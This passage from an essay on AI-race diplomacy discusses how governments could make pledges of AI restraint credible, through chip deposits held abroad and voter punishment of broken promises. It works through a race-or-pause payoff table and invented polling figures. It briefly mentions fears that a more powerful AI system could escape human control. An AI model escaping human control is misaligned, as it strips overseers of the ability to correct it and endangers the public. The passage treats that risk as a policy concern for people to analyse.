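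Patell and Guest see more promise in what they call reducible costs, which a government pays at the start and recovers only by keeping its word. The idea comes from Kai Quek, who gives the example of a state that builds bomb shelters before a war. The shelters are expensive, but they save lives if the state fights, so building them makes its threat to fight more believable. For a promise of restraint, the government has to recover its costs by holding back.

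A government could back its promise by depositing money or other assets worth *D* with an independent third party. If it keeps the promise, it gets *D* back and gains nothing. If it breaks the promise, it gains *V* − *D*. The promise holds if *D* is at least *V*, the same condition as before with the deposit in place of the audience cost. The advantage is that punishment no longer depends on angry voters or on foreign states that still have some leverage.

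One problem is when to return the deposit. If the United States gets it back on a fixed date, it can wait and attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a foreign country, where American companies could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. That deposit could stay in place indefinitely. Another option is to return the assets some years after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI capability, which would give the rival time to catch up or negotiate.

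Setting the size of the deposit is just as difficult. Congress would be unlikely to approve one large enough to deter an aggressive president, and growth driven by AI could make any politically acceptable sum look small. Raising the deposit as the economy grew would help. It might also help to deposit things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as the prized historical artefacts that Patell and Guest mention.

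An aggressive government might also take its assets back by force. The host could threaten to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, but the United States might strike the host and the rival at the same time. That would be harder than attacking the rival alone, though perhaps not much harder for a country with a decisive advantage.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and they doubt whether it should. If it did, the deposit might make voters either more or less likely to punish a leader for breaking the promise. Voters who would not mind a broken promise to China might object to losing billions of dollars' worth of chips. But they might just as easily resent the leader who had given China power over the chips, and support a leader who took them back.

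### When voters want restraint anyway

All of this assumes that breaking the promise would benefit the country. People who fear AI itself may disagree. If they think a more powerful system could escape human control, they want their leader to promise not to build one, and a leader who breaks that promise has, in their view, endangered them as well as deceived them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In the paper's model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing a winner-takes-all race is worth 0. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe in which each state loses *C*, which may be greater than 1.

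A simplified version shows how this changes the usual argument for racing. Suppose the two states are equally capable, a state racing alone is certain to win, and each has an even chance of eventually winning if both pause or both race. One state's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better whenever *C* is greater than about 2.3, meaning that losing control of AI would be more than 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good. But if the rival races, racing is always better, because the danger exists either way. Both states can therefore prefer a joint pause and still end up racing because neither trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues' fuller model also includes cases where catastrophe looks so bad that each state pauses whatever the other does.

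An audience cost makes a joint pause easier to sustain. If breaking a pledge to pause lowers a government's payoff by 0.1, pausing is better whenever *C* exceeds about 1.7, as long as the rival also pauses. If the rival races, pausing is better only if the penalty exceeds 0.425, nearly half the value of winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of *C* are rising, citing warnings from researchers and polls in which most Americans want superintelligence held back until it is safe, but they acknowledge that the conditions for a pause currently look limited. Fear of AI can rise without crossing the threshold, and a government may worry less than its voters do. Two states are also most tempted to race when they are nearly level, which is when each most needs to trust the other.

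### A worried public and a fearful one

The two measures of voter reaction show how much depends on the public's starting point. Suppose that a president has promised not to build AI systems more powerful than today's until independent experts consider them safe. Some voters mainly worry about AI, and others mainly fear losing to a rival. The example uses these invented figures:

- Of the worried voters, 70 percent approve of a president who holds back and 30 percent of one who builds without having promised anything.
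- For voters who fear the rival, these figures are reversed.
- Breaking the promise lowers approval by 16 points among worried voters and by 6 points among the others, who think the country gains from the breach.

If the public were evenly divided, the average penalty would be 11 points, close to the 12 points in the 2014 experiment on staying out of a war. The table compares a public in which 70 percent are worried with one in which 70 percent fear the rival.

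| | Mostly worried about AI | Mostly afraid of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for holding back as promised | 58% | 42% |
| Approval for building without a promise | 42% | 58% |
| Approval for building after promising not to | 29% | 49% |
| Penalty for breaking | 13 points | 9 points |
| Margin for keeping | +29 points | −7 points |

Both publics punish the president for breaking the promise. In the worried public, dislike of the new systems adds 16 points to that penalty, so the president does far better by keeping the promise. In the fearful public, the wish to compete outweighs the penalty, and the president gains 7 points by breaking the promise.

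On these assumptions, keeping the promise is the more popular choice if at least 38 percent of voters are worried. Without a promise, at least 50 percent would have to be worried for holding back to be more popular. The pledge changes which choice is more popular only when the worried share is between those figures. If 70 percent of voters were worried at first, that share would have to fall by 32 points before the president gained by breaking the promise. That is twice the drop in opposition to AI weapons when Gallup asked Americans to suppose that other countries had developed them first.

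These figures assume that everyone learns of the breach. Suppose the president of the worried public builds the system secretly and has a 25 percent chance of being caught before the next election. If nobody finds out, the president keeps the 58 percent approval that voters give for restraint. The expected loss is therefore about 7 points (a quarter of 29), which a president who badly wanted the system might accept. Outside experts who raised the chance of discovery to 75 percent would increase the expected loss to about 22 points. The experts would do much less to restrain a president of the fearful public, who could break the promise openly and become more popular, though they might give the rival some warning.
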